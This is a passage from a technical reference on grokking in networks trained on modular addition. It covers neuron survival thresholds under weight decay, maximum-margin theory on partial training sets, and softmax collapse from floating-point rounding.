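The pruning reduces the frequencies within a neuron from many to one, but a layer of such neurons can still cover all 11. Nanda and colleagues also describe three phases of training, ending with a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the transformer had memorized. This cleanup can also look like a loss of frequencies when it isn't one, because a memorized table has power at every frequency. Removing the table lowers the power nearly everywhere, whether or not the network ever had working groups of neurons at those frequencies.

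As mentioned earlier, decay can also remove whole neurons if they are too small to begin with. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) calls this a survival threshold. While all scores are small, three aligned waves of equal height x in one neuron follow

rate of change of x = Cx² − λx,

where C is a constant and λ the decay. The waves grow only if x starts above λ/C. Put differently, a neuron survives if it would have taken off within a time of 1/λ in the absence of decay.

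The experiments used 80% of the pairs for training, with random labels on a tenth of them.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorized | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Nearly all learned | Nearly all memorized | Nearly 100% |
| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Generalizes |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

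The few neurons that grew had most of their power at one frequency. The paper also compared the 100 neurons with the most concentrated spectra to the 100 with the least. Norms grew mainly in the first group, and correctly labelled pairs drove almost all of that growth.

Such a threshold probably could not reduce 56 frequencies to five by itself. If only 100 of a transformer's 512 neurons survived and their frequencies were independent, they would still cover about 47 of the 56. Most neurons in the actual transformer are also active. The threshold explains sparse neurons well, but the link that an embedding creates between neurons is still needed to explain why they share frequencies.

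### Can a lost frequency come back?

If training kept improving the margin, a network that dropped a useful frequency early should regain it later. No published experiment seems to show this. The closest is a test in which Ding and colleagues saw some frequencies grow back from near zero. But those frequencies were weak only in the embedding and only at the start, while the other layers still had weights of normal size.

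Another rough calculation made for this reference suggests that the answer depends on the architecture. It assumes a squaring network at p = 113, trained on the complete table, whose active neurons have equal norms and the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The network also has a small new neuron with a missing frequency and the right phases. A squaring neuron's relative growth rate is proportional to its norm times the gap it creates per unit of cubed norm at the wrong answers that dominate the loss. On the scale used earlier for G, this gap averages 0.482 for the active neurons and is at most 2 for the new one. The new neuron can therefore grow relatively faster than the others only if its norm is more than about a quarter (0.482/2) of theirs.

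A neuron below the threshold size falls further and further behind, however long training lasts. An L2 penalty doesn't change the threshold, but it makes neurons below it shrink exponentially. In a ReLU network with an embedding, a frequency that has become small in all three layers has the same kind of difficulty growing, because its growth in each layer depends on the product of its weights in the other two.

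In a ReLU network with one-hot inputs, a neuron's relative growth rate doesn't depend on its size, so a missing frequency that widens the critical gap by more than the average active frequency will grow from any positive size. The L2,3 penalty also removes the size threshold for growth in the squaring network, because drive and decay weaken together as a neuron shrinks. These are the two kinds of network in which Morwani and colleagues found every frequency.

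With a penalty of 0.0001 times the squared norm, a missing frequency in the one-hot ReLU network still needs at least 7,300 units of training time to grow a hundredfold. That is 146,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, but only 143 at 51.2. Besides improving the margin, doubling the learning rate may therefore have given late-growing frequencies enough training time to grow.

One could test this by inserting neurons of several sizes with a missing frequency into a trained network and continuing training. The calculation predicts a sharp threshold for squaring units under L2 and none for one-hot ReLU units.

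### Training on part of the table

Grokking requires some pairs to be held out of training, but the theorem of Morwani and colleagues assumes training on all p² pairs. Nobody seems to have derived the maximum-margin solution for training on only some of the pairs.

The maximum-margin solution cannot always be the Fourier solution, because the margin from memorizing grows as the training set shrinks. The lookup network described earlier needs two neurons for each training pair, so its L2,3 margin is inversely proportional to the number of pairs. The all-frequency network keeps the margin γ* on any subset. The two margins are equal at √2 · √p · (p − 1) pairs, which at p = 113 is 1,684 pairs, or 13% of the table. The lookup network has the larger margin on fewer pairs than that, so the all-frequency network cannot be the maximum-margin solution there, and even on more pairs some hybrid could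 beat it. Under the L2 norm, which penalizes large numbers of neurons, the lookup network has a smaller margin than the five-frequency network above about 570 pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on about 3,800 pairs, well above both numbers.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) examines why a network would memorize first even if a solution with a larger margin exists. It proves for several setups that training can have one bias early and another later. With large starting weights, the network first behaves like a kernel method, a linear model whose features stay fixed, and fits the training data without generalizing. A small weight decay then slowly leads it to a solution with a smaller norm, and test accuracy jumps. The proofs need both large starting weights and small decay. The paper adds that margin maximization without decay can also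 produce the late bias, though the jump may be less sudden.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, applied this account to modular addition, using the squaring network with separate input weights. Their argument for the early stage is that, for a kernel method that treats all one-hot inputs alike, the addition table is exactly as hard to learn as a table with randomly relabelled rows, columns and answers. From this symmetry they prove that such a method needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs. With fewer, its expected squared error on the whole table is at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. They note that a large squared error doesn't strictly rule out good accuracy.

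The late-stage analysis limits the largest single weight (the L∞ norm), partly because AdamW is connected to that norm and partly because the L2 norm proved too difficult, as it had for Morwani and colleagues. If the width is at most proportional to p, no weight exceeds a constant, and every training pair has a gap of more than p, then the error rate on the whole table is at most of order √(p^(5/3)/n) for n training pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The number of pairs needed grows like p^(5/3), so the share of the table needed falls as p increases. At p = 113, p^(5/3) is about 2,640, or 21% of the table, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor.

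In their experiments, with 2p^(5/3) training pairs and a very small penalty on the largest weight, networks trained on moduli p from 113 to 433 generalized, and their largest weights did not grow with p. They also found that smaller starting weights shorten the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and can remove it.

These results concern accuracy and don't determine the number of frequencies. Under a limit on the largest weight, a network with five good frequencies has nearly half the gap of a network of the same width with all 56, so a bound of this form can hold for either. Mohamadi and colleagues do remark that their trained networks did not seem to end at Gromov's solution, which contains every frequency with random phases. Nothing in the earlier results of Li and colleagues or of Rangamani suggests that missing pairs reduce the number of frequencies.

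### Where rounding stops training

In the theorems, weights trained without weight decay grow forever, but on a computer, rounding prevents this. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number much smaller than 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. Softmax performs such an addition when the right answer's score is far above the others, so the computed loss and the gradient on that score are both exactly zero.

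Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse and show that it can prevent grokking. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse began before test accuracy rose above chance. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize but stopped when collapse began. In 64-bit arithmetic, they stopped later and generalized further. Deliberately setting the right answer's gradient to zero had much the same effect as the rounding error.

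They trace the problem to weight growth. Once the network classifies the training pairs correctly, most of the gradient points along the existing weights and only scales up the scores. Their optimizer, ⊥Grad, removes this component. In a homogeneous network, only the remaining part of the gradient can change the normalized margin. Networks trained with ⊥Grad generalized almost without delay.

Their other remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows linearly for positive scores and falls off slowly for negative ones. With StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose, so neither decay nor a shrinking norm is necessary for grokking. But StableMax also makes the loss fall as a power of the gap instead of exponentially. Nacson and colleagues proved that for linear networks, losses with such heavy tails do not lead to the maximum-margin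 solution. A network that groks with StableMax is therefore poor evidence for margin maximization, whatever frequencies it uses.

Other workarounds keep the cross-entropy loss. Lyu and Li reached losses of 10⁻⁸⁸¹ by computing each loss relative to the previous epoch's. Barron and colleagues rearranged the formula so that it never adds the small number to 1, which keeps the gradient accurate until m is about 88. The standard formula fails at m = 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and m = 36.7 in 64-bit.

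Adam reaches the 32-bit limit quickly because it scales small gradients up. In one of their runs without decay, on a² + b² modulo 97, it reached the limit in about 1,250 steps. Test accuracy then fell from 61% to 23%, whereas it rose to 85% with the corrected formula. Weight decay doesn't always prevent the problem, since AdamW's usual stopping point of 18.4 is just above the limit of 16.6. On addition modulo 31 with a decay of 1, test accuracy averaged 94% with the standard formula, with repeated setbacks during training, and 100% with the corrected one.
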